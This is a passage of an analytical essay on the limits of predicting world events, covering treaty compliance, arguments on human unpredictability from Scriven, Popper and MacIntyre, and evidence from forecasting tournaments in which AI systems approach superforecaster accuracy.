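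Acting on a forecast can also reveal it. Motta and Ralston describe campaign staff who knew about favourable polls before publication and bet on their own candidates while the price was low. Buying shares in a candidate raises the price, so anyone watching the market could get a hint of the unpublished results. A modeler that traded on its forecasts would reveal them the same way, and more clearly as its bets grew.

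If a state disarms under a treaty because its modeler is confident that a rival will comply, the rival can see the disarmament and infer the forecast. The rival also has more to gain from cheating, because its opponent is now weaker. The modeler therefore has to predict whether the rival will comply after the state has disarmed, rather than while both sides are armed, and the historical record may contain few similar cases.

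The economist Robert Lucas made a related criticism of economic models in 1976. His argument, now known as the Lucas critique, is that patterns in past data depend on what people expected under the policies of the time. When a government changes its policy to exploit a pattern, expectations change and the pattern may disappear. For example, suppose employment has tended to rise when prices rose unexpectedly fast, because firms mistook the higher prices for higher demand. If a government then keeps inflation high to create jobs, firms and workers come to expect it, and the gain in employment soon fades.

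Treaties could fail in the same way. Suppose countries under regular inspection have kept their promises in 96.5% of years. A modeler that assumed they would do the same without inspections might advise ending them as a waste of money, but that would remove the reason for compliance. More records from inspected years wouldn't correct the mistake. The modeler would need to know why governments complied, including what they believed would happen if they didn't.

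A far more capable modeler might understand those reasons much better than any economist or diplomat. But every record of how governments behave comes from a world without such a modeler. A government that knew its rival had one would have new reasons to hide its plans, make its promises more credible, or do something the modeler didn't expect.

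## People who defy prediction, and discoveries not yet made

A government that knows a rival is predicting its actions may try to do whatever the rival least expects. Several philosophers have argued that some human choices are unpredictable even in principle, either because people can defy predictions or because they will learn things that nobody knows yet. These arguments usually assume a predictor about as capable as the people it predicts, and some are weaker when the predictor is far more capable.

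### A person who refuses to be predicted

Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, calls people contrapredictive if they want above all to prove a predictor wrong. An insurer could create such a person by accident if it refuses to cover a careless driver. He can infer that it expects him to crash again, and he may drive more carefully to spite it.

Scriven's argument assumes three things about the person being predicted. She chooses rationally between at least two options and can take any of them. She values surprising the predictor more than the difference between her best option and her worst. She knows what information the predictor has, and can work out everything it implies about her choice before she has to make it.

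Suppose the predictor's information implies that someone determined to defy prediction will choose A. She can work this out too, so she chooses B, and the prediction is false. True information can't imply a false prediction, so if the information was true, it can't have implied A. The same reasoning rules out every other option, so the information supports no prediction of her choice.

Keeping the prediction secret doesn't help, because she can work it out without hearing it. If the predictor allows for her defiance by switching its prediction to B, she can copy that step too. Scriven accepts that her choice has causes and that a scientist might explain it afterwards. He denies only that anyone in the predictor's position could have inferred it in advance.

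### Having enough time

In 1966, Lewis and Richardson pointed out in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* that Scriven assumed, without saying so, that the predictor and the person trying to defy it could both have enough time and computing power at once. The predictor needs enough to finish its calculation, because otherwise its failure shows only that this particular predictor wasn't good enough. The person needs enough to copy that calculation.

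In a simple case, each side has to work through the other's whole calculation and then take ten more steps of its own. The predictor needs 1,010 steps to predict a person who can take 1,000, and the person would need 1,020 to copy that predictor. They can't both finish, however many steps each can take. If only the predictor finishes, its prediction is correct, but if it doesn't finish, it has to guess.

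Lewis and Richardson think the premise looks plausible because it is easy to confuse with the true claim that for any person there could be a predictor with enough computing power, and for any predictor there could be a person with enough. It doesn't follow that two opponents could each have enough against the other, just as there is a larger number than any given number, but no two numbers are each larger than the other.

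A far more capable modeler would finish calculating its prediction when the person trying to defy it could not. She probably wouldn't know what information it had, either. A minister might assume that a foreign modeler relied on her speeches, without realising how much it had inferred from years of her private messages.

Scriven himself allows for this exception. He says that a contrapredictive person is predictable if she is wrong about what the predictor knows, if the information she thinks it has implies a definite prediction, and if the information it actually has lets it foresee her reaction. For example, if the minister stays away from a summit to surprise rivals who she thinks expect her there, a modeler that foresaw her reasoning would also foresee her absence.

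A person trying to defy prediction might notice that her surprises kept failing. Scriven therefore advises a predictor with secret information to save it until it can bring a large gain. If a modeler followed this advice, a government that had often surprised the modeler in small matters would be wrong to assume it could do the same in a large one.

The person trying to defy prediction could also get help. In reply to a similar objection, Scriven says that what one observer can learn about her, another may learn too, so she can employ her own observers. If two states had equally capable modelers, neither could count on finishing its prediction first. To defeat Scriven's argument, the modeler has to be more capable than everything its opponent can use, which may include much more than a human brain.

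### What a coin protects

The weaker side can also avoid prediction without copying any calculation. In the game of matching pennies, two players each secretly choose heads or tails. One wins if the choices match and the other wins if they differ. If the second player lets a fair coin decide, and the first chooses heads with probability *h*, the chance of a match is

*h*/2 + (1 − *h*)/2 = 1/2.

The first player's intelligence can affect only *h*, and the result doesn't depend on *h*, so a modeler of any ability wins half the time. With *n* equally likely options, it guesses correctly with probability 1/*n*.

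The guarantee holds only if the modeler can't see the result before choosing, tamper with the device or predict how the coin will land. Scriven recommends a quantum device for randomness that is unpredictable in principle, but thinks people could easily improvise a physical or mental procedure as unpredictable as a roulette wheel. A mental procedure would be risky against a far more capable modeler. If the modeler found a pattern that let it predict the player's choices 60% of the time, it would win 60% of the games.

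Lewis and Richardson note that a person who chooses with a randomizing device is only as unpredictable as the device, so randomness doesn't support Scriven's claim about a special limit on predicting people. Randomizing may still be enough for someone who only wants to avoid being predicted. Scriven calculates that copying the predictor beats choosing at random by *u*/*n*, where *u* is the value of surprise and *n* is the number of options. The difference is half of *u* with two options but only a twentieth with twenty. A weaker side can therefore make up much of its disadvantage by finding more options.

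Scriven illustrates this with a Cold War example in which the Soviet Union might bomb either New York or Los Angeles. If the United States concentrates its missile defences around one city, they have a 75% chance of stopping an attack there. If it can only guess the target, its chance of stopping the attack is 37.5%. With three more possible target cities, that chance falls to 15%.

When one option is better than another, a fair coin is no longer the best way to choose between them. Suppose a government that wants to break a treaty can hide a laboratory at either of two sites, and inspectors can search only one. An undiscovered laboratory is worth 10 to the government at the better site and 6 at the other, and a discovered one is worth nothing. If the government uses the better site with probability *q*, its average gain is 6(1 − *q*) when the inspectors search that site and 10*q* when they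 search the other. These gains are equal when *q* is 0.375.

The government can guarantee itself an average gain of 3.75 by randomly choosing the better site 37.5% of the time, as long as the modeler can't see or predict the random choice. A fair coin would guarantee only 3. The modeler can predict the site 62.5% of the time by always naming the worse one, but searching there won't reduce the government's average gain below 3.75. The inspectors can also choose at random, which would protect them from a cheating government with a better modeler.

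A modeler can know the odds of a random choice even if it can't predict the outcome. If it knew a government would toss a coin to choose between two options, it could still give a well-calibrated forecast of 50% and prepare for both results. It could also rely on anything true of both options. Scriven notes that predictions become safer as they become less specific. If someone chooses at random among ten options, a prediction that she won't choose the seventh is right 90% of the time.

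Random choice also protects quick decisions by a few people from prediction better than it protects slow decisions by many. A government could toss a coin to decide whether to build a forbidden weapon, but if it then went ahead, it would have to hire engineers and buy materials, which might reveal the decision. If voters in a large election each tossed a coin, their choices would mostly cancel out.

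Many people don't want to surprise anyone. A government that wants others to trust its promises, for example, has good reason to be predictable, and neither Scriven's argument nor the coin makes its conduct harder to foresee.

### A box with two lights

Greater ability doesn't help a modeler that has to reveal its prediction to the person concerned. *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael, 2019) describes a box with a red light and a green light. When someone enters a prediction of which light it will flash, it flashes the other, so no prediction entered into the box can be correct. Extra time or computing power doesn't help the modeler, because the box is given the prediction and doesn't have to reproduce the calculation behind it.

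Philosophers call this the paradox of predictability. If the laws of nature are deterministic, an intelligence like Laplace's should be able to predict what the box will do, yet the box falsifies every prediction it receives. Dorst, in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, compares the paradox to Alan Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If such a program existed, someone could use it to write a second program that checks whether it will itself stop and then does the opposite.

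Dorst notes that an intelligence outside the universe could predict the box perfectly, because its prediction would not be a physical event that could affect the box. The problem arises when a predictor is inside the universe and its prediction helps cause the outcome.

Philosophers disagree about why an insider can't have the perfect foresight that determinism seems to allow. Limits on physical measurement don't fully explain it. Dorst points out that the box could operate soon after the prediction, before small errors had time to grow, and could work despite them.

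Ismael argues that no insider can know enough about the present to be certain of the future. Because nothing travels faster than light, an event a year from now could depend on anything now within a light year. But light from the edge of that region takes a year to arrive. Dorst finds this explanation inadequate. He argues instead that the laws of nature are patterns in all of history, including the future, so an insider can't know all the laws if its future contains a box that will falsify the insider's predictions.

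The speed of light hardly limits predictions about treaties, because light could travel between any two points on Earth in less than a tenth of a second and events beyond the solar system rarely affect politics. More practically, Ismael argues that predictors interfere with whatever they are part of. This interference is negligible for someone predicting tides in New Zealand, but Ismael calls it "extremely disruptive in the social domain".

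The modeler could become more like an outside observer by keeping its predictions secret, but only if nobody acted on them, which would make them useless.

### Discoveries that can't be foreseen

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that no scientific method can predict the course of history, at least to the extent that it depends on new knowledge. The growth of knowledge strongly affects history, he reasoned, and no scientific method can predict what people will come to know. He accepted that other kinds of social prediction were possible.

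The second step depends on Popper's argument that no predictor, human or machine, can scientifically predict its own future results. If a predictor worked out today what it would discover next year, it would already have made the discovery. Popper extended this to groups of predictors and concluded that no society can predict its own future knowledge.

The limit on forecasting one's own discoveries applies to human scientists predicting human science, because they belong to the society whose knowledge is growing. A modeler that already knew much more could foresee many human discoveries, as a chemistry teacher can foresee what her students will find in the laboratory. It would still have to predict who would make each discovery and when, which might depend on funding, rivalry and luck.

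In *After Virtue* (1981), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre uses an example of Popper's in which someone in the Old Stone Age predicts that a person will invent the wheel within ten years. When asked what a wheel is, he describes the rim, spokes and hub, and realises he has just invented it. MacIntyre concludes that nobody can predict a radically new concept, because stating the prediction requires already having the concept. He doesn't count flying machines as radically new, since anyone familiar with birds and machines could combine the two ideas.

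But if the predictor had kept the idea of the wheel to himself, he could have correctly predicted that his neighbours would invent it. His prediction failed because he shared the idea with them. A far more capable modeler could likewise work out a new idea privately and then estimate when people would reach it.

MacIntyre also argued that logic makes the future of mathematics unpredictable. The logician Alonzo Church had shown that no procedure can decide, for every statement in a sufficiently rich system, whether it has a proof. MacIntyre inferred that no program could identify even some of the unproved statements that mathematicians would prove within ten years. This doesn't follow, because a program could search for proofs and find some of them, even though it couldn't decide every case. It could then estimate which of those proofs mathematicians were likely to find. Such a prediction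 would be consistent with Popper's argument, because the program would have made the discoveries first.

Popper's limit still applies to the modeler's own discoveries. Suppose that in the third year of a treaty, the modeler finds a cheap way to detect hidden laboratories. Cheating becomes much riskier, so governments that would have broken the treaty now keep it. The modeler couldn't have included the details of this method in a forecast made on the day of signing. It might have estimated from its past rate of discovery that it had a 30% chance of finding some such method, but it couldn't have known what the method would detect or how governments would try to evade it.

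Greater ability therefore helps the modeler foresee what humans will discover, but it may also make more of society's future depend on things the modeler itself hasn't discovered yet. The modeler could reduce this dependence by keeping its discoveries to itself, or by not looking for any that would affect the treaty. If there were several equally capable modelers, it would also have to predict what the others would discover and release. Popper's extension to groups means they couldn't avoid the limit by pooling their forecasts.

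### MacIntyre's four sources

MacIntyre had first argued, in *Predictability and Explanation in the Social Sciences* (1972), that scientific explanation requires a kind of predictability that social events lack, and that attempts to explain them scientifically are therefore bound to fail. Morrison rejected this argument in *Do Social Events Defy Scientific Prediction?* (1972), replying that if it were right, there could be no social science.

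There are good reasons to doubt that all social events are unpredictable. In *Social Emergence and Unpredictability*, Lohse (2024) compares three other arguments for this kind of claim with what social scientists actually do, and rejects all three. The arguments rest on the way an organisation's history changes its responses, on chaos, and on a supposed gap between laws about individuals and laws about groups.

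Lohse also discusses Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which people move if too many of their neighbours belong to the other group. Even if people tolerate up to 70% of their neighbours being from the other group, a mixed town separates into uniform neighbourhoods. Nobody can deduce the pattern directly from the rules, but a computer can predict it by simulating the moves faster than real people would make them. Lohse adds that when philosophers of social science discuss prediction, they mean predicting roughly how a group will develop, with some probability, not exactly what it will do on a given day.

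*After Virtue* names four sources of unpredictability, the first of which is radically new concepts, such as the wheel. Taylor (1972), in *A Response to MacIntyre*, had suggested a related source, that many human events partly consist of how people interpret themselves. For example, whether a government has "broken" a treaty may depend on whether it and its neighbours come to regard some new technology as a weapon. A modeler might correctly predict everything the government's engineers do and still be wrong about whether anyone will call it a breach.

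MacIntyre's second source of unpredictability is decisions the predictor hasn't made yet. If a chess player is still choosing between two moves, she can't say which she will make. An observer might be able to predict her move, but he also has decisions to make, and some of them may affect her. If he doesn't know what he will do, he can't know how she will respond.

Any modeler that acts on the people it predicts faces a further limit, which Scriven's and Popper's arguments largely leave out. Its forecast can depend on a choice it hasn't yet made, even if nobody defies the forecast or discovers anything new. Suppose a modeler advises its government on whether to sell a neighbour advanced radar. It knows the neighbour has a 95% chance of keeping a treaty if the sale goes ahead and a 60% chance if not. If it thinks it is equally likely to recommend either course, and that its government will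 follow its advice, its overall forecast is 77.5%. Studying the neighbour more closely won't tell it which of the two chances applies, because that depends on its own recommendation.

The modeler can remove this uncertainty by making its decision early. Ismael notes that a predictor asked what it is about to display can't be wrong, because whatever it displays is the answer. A modeler can similarly know what it will do by choosing it. But if it commits to a ten-year policy now, it can't respond to what it learns later.

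MacIntyre's third source is **strategic interaction**, in which people try to predict one another while remaining unpredictable themselves. Each has to consider what the other thinks she will do, what the other thinks she thinks, and so on. Each also has a reason to mislead the other, and often outside observers. Both difficulties are smaller for a modeler far more capable than the people it is predicting. People can follow this reasoning only so far, and a modeler that knew where they would stop could go one step further. It might also detect lies that would fool a human.

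It is harder to know which game people are playing. MacIntyre describes pay talks between a union, an employer and the government. Some of the union's leaders will soon retire and want well-paid jobs with the employer or the government. The employer wants an unrelated government contract, and one official is thinking of running for office in a district where workers' votes matter. A modeler that knew only the official demands would miss these motives. A far more capable modeler might discover them, but over ten years new players with new aims would also appear. Scriven's argument doesn't address this problem because it assumes a fixed list of options and a known aim.

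MacIntyre's last source of unpredictability is pure contingency, meaning that trivial accidents can have enormous effects. The traditional example is Pascal's remark that the history of the world would have been different if Cleopatra's nose had been shorter. Such accidents can happen without any defiance or discovery. A cabinet minister who always votes as everyone expects, and never learns anything new, can still miss a decisive vote because her car breaks down.

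A far more capable modeler might know in advance that the cabinet was evenly split and that one absence would matter. It could estimate how often ministers miss votes, and perhaps arrange a second car. If it could only make a forecast on the day the treaty was signed, years before the vote, it would have little chance of foreseeing the breakdown, and it might not even know that this minister would be in the cabinet.

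## How accurately world events are forecast, and how much room is left

Defiance, new ideas and accidents guarantee that some forecasts will fail. Forecasting tournaments measure how often forecasters are wrong about elections, wars and policy. The organisers ask many people the same precisely worded questions, such as whether a government will fall by a certain date, and score the answers once the outcome is known.

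### From experts to superforecasters

The psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting forecasts of world events in the 1980s. Over about twenty years, 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living gave him tens of thousands of probability estimates. On average they did only slightly better than chance, and worse than simple statistical rules such as assuming that recent trends would continue.

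In 2011 IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, started a forecasting tournament with 100 to 150 geopolitical questions a year. Tetlock's team won by recruiting thousands of volunteers, finding the most accurate 2%, whom he called superforecasters, and having them work together. Most superforecasters had no access to secret information, so much of other forecasters' error on the same questions must have been learning error.

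Most of the tournament's questions closed within a year, and Tetlock was much less hopeful about longer horizons. In *Superforecasting* (2015, with Dan Gardner), he reported that the accuracy of experts in his earlier research fell towards chance by about five years out. How fast accuracy falls depends on the subject. When he and his colleagues later scored forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about events up to 25 years ahead, specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not which national borders would change.

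### Why accuracy falls with time

Accuracy falls with time even in systems that aren't chaotic. Suppose the warmth of relations between two governments, measured from its long-run average, is each year ρ times what it was the year before, plus a shock that nobody could foresee. The best forecast for *t* years ahead is ρ^*t* times today's value, and its R² is

ρ^(2*t*).

If ρ is 0.8, the best possible R² is 0.64 for next year, 0.11 for the fifth year and 0.01 for the tenth. For something that changes more slowly, with a ρ of 0.98, it is still 0.67 in the tenth year. A modeler that already knows today's value can beat these figures only by foreseeing some of the shocks. A treaty's survival probably depends both on things that change slowly, such as the countries' relative wealth, and on things that can change overnight, such as who is in office.

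*The knowability of the future* analysed about one million prediction market contracts on four platforms, with horizons from hours to years, and found that events priced at a given probability happened at about that rate. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports that the study also found systematic bias in some highly consequential areas. The study concludes that the future may be knowable earlier than people often assume, but good calibration is weak support for this, because a market could be well calibrated years in advance just by pricing every treaty at the average survival rate.

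*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) found that market prices become less reliable at long horizons. It measured the bias with a calibration slope *b*, which relates a price *p* to the actual frequency *q* of the event. Leaving out a constant, the relationship is

ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)) = *b* ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

A slope of 1 means that prices match how often events happen, and a higher slope means that prices are too close to 50%. The average slope was 0.99 in the last hour before an event was settled and 1.32 when settlement was more than a month away. At a slope of 1.32, events priced at 70% happen about 75% of the time. The bias was larger in politics, where events priced at 70% one week ahead happened about 83% of the time.

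Part of this bias may come from the time value of money rather than from traders' beliefs. A contract that is certain to pay a dollar in two years is worth about 91 cents today to someone who could earn 5% a year elsewhere. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (2026) proposes dividing each price by a discount factor, estimated from contracts whose outcomes are nearly certain, before testing whether accuracy falls at longer horizons. A modeler could correct a bias this regular, so it isn't part of the irreducible error.

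Good records of forecasts that look decades ahead are scarce. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, studied long-range forecasting and found many old predictions too vague to score. A 1964 forecast, for example, expected "reliable weather forecasts" to come into use between 1972 and 1988 but didn't define "reliable". We therefore know much more about how well people forecast the next few months than about how well they forecast the tenth year of a treaty.

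### Armed conflict

Wars are a hard test because most countries are at peace most of the time, and the useful skill is anticipating changes between peace and war. Suppose 150 countries are at peace, and each has a 0.1% chance of going to war in any given month. A forecaster who always predicts peace will be right 99.9% of the time but miss all of the roughly two wars that begin each year. She can also do well on countries already at war by predicting that the fighting will continue.

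*The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition in which research teams had to predict how many people would be killed in armed conflicts involving states, for every country and every month from July 2024 to June 2025. Teams had to submit a probability distribution, whereas an earlier competition had required them to predict the change in the number of deaths. A team could therefore say that a country would most likely have no deaths but had a 2% chance of more than a thousand.

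A standard way to score such a distribution extends the Brier score. For every possible death toll, the scorer takes the probability the forecaster gave to a toll no higher than that, subtracts 1 if the actual toll was no higher or 0 if it was higher, and squares the difference. The score is the sum of these squares, so lower is better. A forecaster who gave some probability to a disaster scores better when one occurs than a forecaster who predicted only calm, but slightly worse in every quiet month.

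*Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts using Observed Markov Models* (2024), which describes one of the entries, explains that the teams also submitted predictions for 2018 to 2023. Those years are a weaker test, because a researcher who knows which wars broke out can adjust her model, even unintentionally, until it would have predicted them. The forecasts for 2024–25 were made before the deaths occurred, but they reached only a year ahead.

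### AI systems reach the level of the best humans

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's ongoing test. Half of the test's questions come from databases on subjects such as share prices and armed conflict. The other half come from forecasting sites and prediction markets, and often concern one-off events.

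Cassi AI's system ranked first, followed by systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. It breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several language models and uses another model to assess their reasoning. Its *p*-value against the superforecasters was 0.41. If the two were equally accurate, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to one side about 41% of the time. The institute described the results as more consistent with parity than with AI being better.

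Good Judgment, a company that grew out of Tetlock's project, objected in *Not So Fast*. It sells forecasts by human superforecasters, so it has a financial interest in the answer, but its objections can be checked.

ForecastBench's human forecasts date from July 2024. Since then the AI systems have answered new questions and the superforecasters haven't, so the institute has to adjust statistically for how hard each set of questions was, and it acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. According to Good Judgment, the superforecasters also worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although experiments in Tetlock's project had shown that teams do better than individuals. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Until its results appear, ForecastBench can't show how the best humans would do on the questions the newest systems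 answer.

Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy market prices. ForecastBench gives forecasters a recent price for each market question, and the forecasts of GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), by a pseudonymous analyst, tested how much of the models' performance copying could explain. On an index where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100, the institute's own baseline models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Most of their apparent skill therefore came from the market, and submitting the price unchanged would have scored higher, at 70.9.

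But copying market prices is a poor explanation for the 76.6 scored by the best system, Cassi's. The prices that forecasters saw were ten days old, but even submitting the latest prices on the day forecasts were due would have scored only 72.3. The superforecasters, who scored 75.6, had also seen market prices, and some referred to them in their reasoning. Dominus found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the prices they were shown. No entry did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. The superforecasters' score rests on only 57 market questions, so the one-point difference between them and Cassi's system means very little.

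Metaculus runs a comparison without a frozen baseline. Each season, ten professional forecasters with excellent records on the site answer some of the same questions as the AI systems, or bots, at the same time. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots, though a bot could still look up prices for similar questions on other sites. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another, while the bots had 90 minutes.

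The score for a yes-or-no question that resolves yes is

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability),

so a negative score means that the bots gave less probability to what happened. In the second quarter of 2025, the team of the ten best bots averaged −20.03. That is like giving 57% to something that happens when the professionals give it 70%. In spring 2026 the average was −1.25. In summer 2026, according to Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, it was −0.26, which is like 69.8% against 70%. The summer difference was nowhere near significant (*p* = 0.935). Individual professionals kept more of a lead, and four of the ten still ranked above every individual bot, down from nine in the spring.

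A tournament of this size is too small to show whether bots or professionals are slightly better. The spring comparison used 99 questions, and the 95% confidence interval for the score difference ran from −4.87 to 2.37. This implies that the difference on individual questions typically varied by about 18 points. Metaculus would need about 1,300 questions to detect a true lead of one point at two standard errors. If the bots overtake the professionals by a small margin, confirming the lead may take years of tournaments.

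In 2025, the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that language models couldn't compete with the best humans on social and political questions, but he changed his mind within a year. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he explains that he had overestimated the importance of hard-to-explain judgment. Human forecasters often use judgment in place of analysis that would take too long, and an AI system can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. One system read election results in Amharic for a question about Ethiopia. De Neufville works with Preseen, the company that built that system, so he isn't a neutral judge, but his new view is consistent with the Metaculus scores.

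All these results concern short horizons. The spring questions on Metaculus, for example, covered events from January to May 2026.

### The case that little room is left

If the best human forecasters are already close to the limit of possible accuracy, AI systems that have caught up with them will soon stop improving. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, expect that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, because most of the remaining error is irreducible.

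Daniel Reeves agrees with them about forecasting, though he expects AI to become far better than humans at most other things. In AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, he compares most predictions to forecasting next month's weather. He bases this partly on *Prediction Without Markets* (Goel, Reeves and colleagues, 2010), which compared prediction markets with very simple statistical models on more than 7,000 American football games, nearly 20,000 baseball games and 97 films.

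The football model used only the home teams' win rate (58%) and the share of its last 16 games that each team had won. It missed the final points difference by about 13.7 points, compared with 13.3 for the Las Vegas betting market, a gap of 3%. In baseball a similar model did as well as the market. For films, a model based on the number of cinema screens and web searches had an error only 6% larger than the market's.

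The argument that these figures imply a low ceiling on forecasting accuracy relies on three claims: sophisticated methods barely beat simple ones in these domains, a small gap means little predictable structure is left, and most world events are like these domains. The first claim is well supported, although percentages of error can make a gap look smaller than it is. For example, measured against a forecast that ignores which teams are playing, the simple football model has an R² of about 0.11 and the market about 0.16, so the market explains about 50% more of the variation.

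The study's own results contradict the second step. For films, the market's R² was about 0.88 and the simple model's was about 0.87, measured against guessing the average takings every time. The gap between simple and sophisticated methods was therefore small both in football, where about 84% of the variation remained unexplained, and in films, where only about 12% did. We can infer little from the size of the gap about how much error is left, and nothing about how much of that error a better modeler could remove. The film model was also less simple than it looks, because it used the number of screens showing each film, which cinemas decide partly by predicting how many people will come.

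Scott Alexander disputes the third step in an August 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten. He argues that sport is designed to be hard to predict. Salary caps and draft systems keep teams evenly matched, because nobody would watch a game whose result was obvious. Politics has no such rules, and many political questions are easy to forecast. A forecaster can be at least 99% sure that the United States won't bomb Canada next month, while the best team in a league might still lose one game in ten to the worst.

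Goel and colleagues had anticipated this objection and repeated their football analysis on lopsided games, in which a winning team played a losing one. The market still beat the simple model by only a few per cent. But they defined lopsided loosely, counting a team that had won 9 of its last 16 games as a winning team and one that had lost 9 as a losing team. Under the model, the better of those two has only a 64% chance of winning at home. Baseball is better evidence for Reeves, since it has no salary cap and its games were even harder to predict than football's. But it is still a sport, so we can learn little about elections from it.

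Alexander also points out that professional forecasters on Metaculus beat a constant forecast of 50% by 0.13 Brier points, whereas the football market beat it by only 0.04. World events are therefore more predictable than football games, at least on the questions Metaculus chooses. Some of the forecasters' advantage requires no knowledge of individual events. In the spring tournament, 67% of yes-or-no questions resolved no, so a forecaster who knew only that and answered 33% every time would gain about 0.03. More importantly, the 0.13 measures error that forecasters have already removed, so it can't show how much of the remaining 0.12 is removable.

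Reeves says in a footnote that his claim covers the next couple of years and may not hold for "an actual superintelligence". His argument is therefore about whether current AI systems will soon far outperform humans, and he doesn't propose a limit for a far more capable modeler.

### Three guesses at the ceiling

Alexander thinks there is about a 70% chance that AI will end up far better than top human forecasters. To estimate how much better, he used a rough scale based on Metaculus scores, on which an average person scores 0, professional forecasters score about 35 and perfect forecasts score about 100. He then made three comparisons, which he calls anchors:

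| If the best AI improved on the best humans by as much as... | Highest score | Average probability given to the true outcome when a market says 50% |
|---|---|---|
| prediction markets improved on simple models | 56 | 54% |
| Samotsvety, a team of exceptional forecasters, improved on ordinary superforecasters | 65 | 56% |
| chess programs improved on the best human players | 85 | 62% |

Gains of 4 to 12 points sound small, but they would require a modeler to see quite a lot that the market had missed. Suppose half of the events priced at 50% happen, and a well-calibrated modeler can sort them into two equal groups, with chances of 0.5 + *d* and 0.5 − *d*. The average probability it gives to the outcome that occurs is

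(0.5 + *d*)² + (0.5 − *d*)² = 0.5 + 2*d*².

For this to equal 54%, *d* must be 0.14, so the modeler would be separating events with a 64% chance from events with a 36% chance. For 62%, it would be separating events with a 74% chance from events with a 26% chance. Its expected Brier score on these questions would be 0.23 in the first case and 0.19 in the second, compared with the market's 0.25. Even on the most optimistic anchor, about three quarters of the uncertainty would remain on questions the market prices at 50%.

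The anchors are very speculative. Two of them depend on Samotsvety's score, which Alexander puts at 50 based on the team's own account of its record. He mentions that a reviewer thought 40 was more realistic. At 40, Samotsvety's lead over professional forecasters would shrink from 15 points to 5, which would lower the second anchor from 65 to 45 and the third from 85 to about 55.

A more serious problem with the chess anchor is that it can't show how much forecasting error is irreducible. Chess programs can now beat top players even after giving up material worth 2.4 pawns, which Alexander rounds up to 3. He estimates that this is about three times the difference between the world champion and an average grandmaster, so he adds three times Samotsvety's lead. But chess has fixed rules and no hidden information, so all of a human player's shortfall from perfect play is learning error. The comparison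 might indicate how much learning error the best human forecasters make, but a score of 85 might still be above the ceiling set by irreducible error.

Alexander acknowledges most of these weaknesses. He describes his calculations as napkin maths, says he relied on AI for some of them, and notes that the scale is logarithmic, so equal steps don't represent equal progress. His anchors are best read as illustrations of what moderate progress would look like. They don't rule out a ceiling just above today's best forecasters, or one much higher.

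He also suggests that some questions have almost no irreducible uncertainty, such as whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050, because someone who fully understood AI and economics could work out the answer. This seems too optimistic, because the answer also depends on laws nobody has yet proposed, on wars that may disrupt the supply of computer chips, and on how governments respond to such forecasts.

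### What disagreement and training reveal

Even without an estimate of the ceiling, it is possible to prove that the best forecasters haven't reached it. Suppose two forecasters give probabilities *f* and *g* for the same event, and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. The squared error of their average forecast is

½(*f* − *y*)² + ½(*g* − *y*)² − ¼(*f* − *g*)².

If two forecasters are equally accurate over many questions but sometimes disagree, the average of their forecasts is more accurate than either one's. The bots and the professionals on Metaculus had almost the same average score in 2026, but their scores on individual questions often differed, so they must often have given different probabilities. If they typically differed by 10 percentage points, averaging their forecasts would lower a Brier score of 0.12 to 0.1175. That improvement is small, but anyone who can see both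 sets of forecasts can get it without new information or deeper understanding.

Training gives further evidence of learning error, at least in language models. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) used news articles to write about 52,000 questions without a fixed list of answers, such as who would become Ukraine's next prime minister. They trained a small language model on these questions, rewarding it for correct answers and well-calibrated probabilities, then tested it on events from May to August 2025, after its training data ended. It matched much larger commercial models. Since training let a small model catch up, the larger ones had not been making the best use of the information they had.

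Giving the model relevant news articles also improved its forecasts a lot, even though the researchers used only articles published at least a month before the question was due to be settled. Neither improvement shows how much better forecasts could get. Chandak and colleagues accept that social systems have a ceiling on predictability, but write that "we do not yet know where that ceiling lies in the real world".

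Their questions are also closer to what a modeler of treaties would need than the yes-or-no questions in most tournaments. A question about whether a government will leave a treaty because of a border dispute already names the possible cause. A modeler that has to rely on the treaty must think of the possible causes itself, and a forecaster can do very well in tournaments without doing this.

### When nearly everyone errs in the same direction

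Good average scores can hide errors that affect many questions at once. If nearly all forecasters underestimate how fast AI is improving, they will be wrong about companies' revenue, test scores and many other things at the same time. Dozens of questions about AI may therefore amount to only a few independent tests of their accuracy.

Asking more forecasters doesn't improve a prediction if they all make the same mistake for the same reason. A good forecasting record on other subjects may not help much either. According to Astral Codex Ten, AI experts have predicted the course of AI better than superforecasters have.

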